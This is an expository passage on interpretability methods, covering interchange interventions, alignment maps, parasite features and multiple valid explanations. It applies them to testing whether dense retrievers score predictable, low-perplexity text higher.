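For a ranker, a simple hypothesis might be that, for a given query,

score = content value − 5 × perplexity

Suppose the base document has a content value of 80 and a perplexity of 2, so it scores 70. The source document has a perplexity of 1. If a location holds only perplexity, copying its activations from the source should raise the base document's score to 75, whatever the source is about. If the score is 78 with a source on the same subject and 71 with a source on another subject, the location also holds content.

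Real networks rarely pass such a test on every pair, so Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gives the predicted result. They tested two networks on sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every" and "not every". A BERT model with 88% accuracy on the test cases matched parts of the hypothesised graph on a substantial share of 1,000 examples, and the graph describes the model only on the examples where the swaps work. A simpler network with 46% accuracy matched the graph on far fewer examples.

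Another way to relax the standard is to allow a margin of error. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls an interpretation faithful if its output is within a chosen distance of the output of the circuit, the part of the network under study. The paper notes that every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. A graph of six variables is useful because it leaves out most of the detail, and researchers should report how much accuracy it loses as a result.

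### Descriptions that fit too easily

Networks usually spread information over many activations, so researchers cannot expect a single neuron to represent a variable in the causal graph. Instead, they use a function called an alignment map to convert the activations into new coordinates, swap one or more of these coordinates, and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search, a common method, trains this map so that the swaps produce the results the causal graph predicts. A good fit is weaker evidence for the graph when the map is more flexible.

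Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm that solves a task can fit any network that solves it, if the map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables can be any reversible function. The other main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can lead to every output. The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers could learn it from limited data.

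Experiments show that such a map can be easy to learn. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With a flexible map, the swaps gave the predicted result in 100% of test cases, even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Much of the structure that seemed to be in those models must therefore have come from the trained map. Maps limited to rotating the coordinates came close to a perfect fit only in a fully trained model.

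Restricting the map to simple functions helps but isn't enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that even a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a network into one coordinate, where one direction separates the inputs by some feature and the other changes the output. Swapping that coordinate then makes the feature appear to control the output, and the researchers call the result a parasite feature. In one test, they made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to determine whether the verb was singular or plural.

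Dense retrievers are especially prone to this problem. Moving a passage's embedding in the direction of the query's embedding always raises the score, so there is always a direction that changes the output. The problem also requires a direction that separates passages by the property in question.

In this invented example, a passage's embedding has two entries, p and r. Entry p is 1 for predictable passages and −1 for unpredictable ones, but the query's embedding is (0, 1), so the score is r. A map replaces p and r with their sum and difference.

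| Passage | p | r | Sum | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| Unpredictable | −1 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| Unpredictable, with the sum from the predictable passage | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |

Both original passages score 3, and predictability (p) has no effect on the score. Swapping the sum raises the score to 4, which makes predictability appear to add a point, because the map turns a difference in p into a change in r.

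One way to detect this is to delete p, which leaves the score at 3. Sutter and colleagues ran a similar check on a language model that adds two-digit numbers. They had found a coordinate that seemed to hold the carried 1, as in 27 + 64. Deleting the two dimensions behind the map reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at 99.1%. A model that relied on this coordinate to carry should have made many more mistakes. The check is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

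They also moved inputs to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. For a genuine feature, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, singular and plural sentences were separated along one direction, but the output changed along another.

### Several descriptions of one network

A network may have more than one perfect description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check whether at least one input is true and rule out the case where both are, or it could check separately for each case where only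 one input is true.

The researchers found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone. On average, each part had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the network's activations, with at least one for each algorithm. Passing the interchange test therefore did not identify the algorithm or its location.

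Larger networks allowed more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and activations rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number of matches, up to about four tasks. These networks are far smaller than any retriever, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why.

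They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. If its purpose is to predict or control the output, several explanations can serve equally well. A correction for source bias, for example, can work without identifying the cause. But the claim that retrievers overrate predictable text is about one possible cause of that bias, so it needs evidence against the others.

### What a graph can establish from outside

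Researchers can learn how a network responds to changes in its input without looking inside it. The average effect of a specified edit is correct for the documents and queries tested, even if effects interact and vary between queries. Researchers can also report how many individual effects have the opposite sign to the average.

Experiments that change only a model's inputs or training data can also test explanations. Researchers did this by lengthening passages and by training with different negatives, and they didn't need to find a neuron for length or fluency.

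A graph also helps to plan such experiments, since it shows which other properties an edit might change and which to keep fixed. But no number of external tests can show that the network contains a variable corresponding to perplexity, because two networks with different internal computations can give the same scores to every test document.

### Joint evidence for perplexity

To show that perplexity itself acts as a shortcut, researchers would need results from outside and inside the network that agree. From outside, pairs of texts edited to differ only in perplexity would need to show the predicted score gap, whatever kind of edit was used.

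Patching activations between the two texts of each pair could then show where the difference arises. Researchers should choose the location using one set of pairs and test it on others by swapping activations between documents about different subjects. If a perplexity difference of 0.4 corresponds to a score difference of 4 points, copying the location's activations from the more predictable document should raise the other document's score by about 4 points, whatever the more predictable document is about. If the score gaps differ between queries, the prediction should allow for that.

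Controls would guard against a fit produced by the search method itself. The same search should fail in a retriever with random weights and for a meaningless property, such as whether a text has an even number of letters. Removing the location's activations should eliminate the score gap in ordinary use and leave the ranking of equally predictable documents almost unchanged. If the shortcut comes from relevance labels, the effect should also be weaker in a retriever whose training negatives resembled the positives.

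The score comparison between paired texts and the swaps inside the network could also disagree. If there is a reliable score gap but no clear location for the effect, that would mean predictability affects the ranking through many parts of the network. The small graph would then be a fair summary of the retriever's behaviour but not of its computation. If swaps at a location change the score but the retriever shows no gap between the paired texts, that location would probably be a parasite feature.

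Huang and colleagues have evidence from outside the model for one variable, perplexity, and from inside it for another, the machine-minus-human direction. To connect the two, researchers could average the embedding differences between texts that differ only in perplexity and compare the result with the machine-minus-human direction. A cosine similarity of 0.9 would mean that perplexity, or something closely tied to it, accounts for 81% of that direction's squared length. A similarity of 0.3 would mean that it accounts for 9%, and that other properties of machine text account for the rest.
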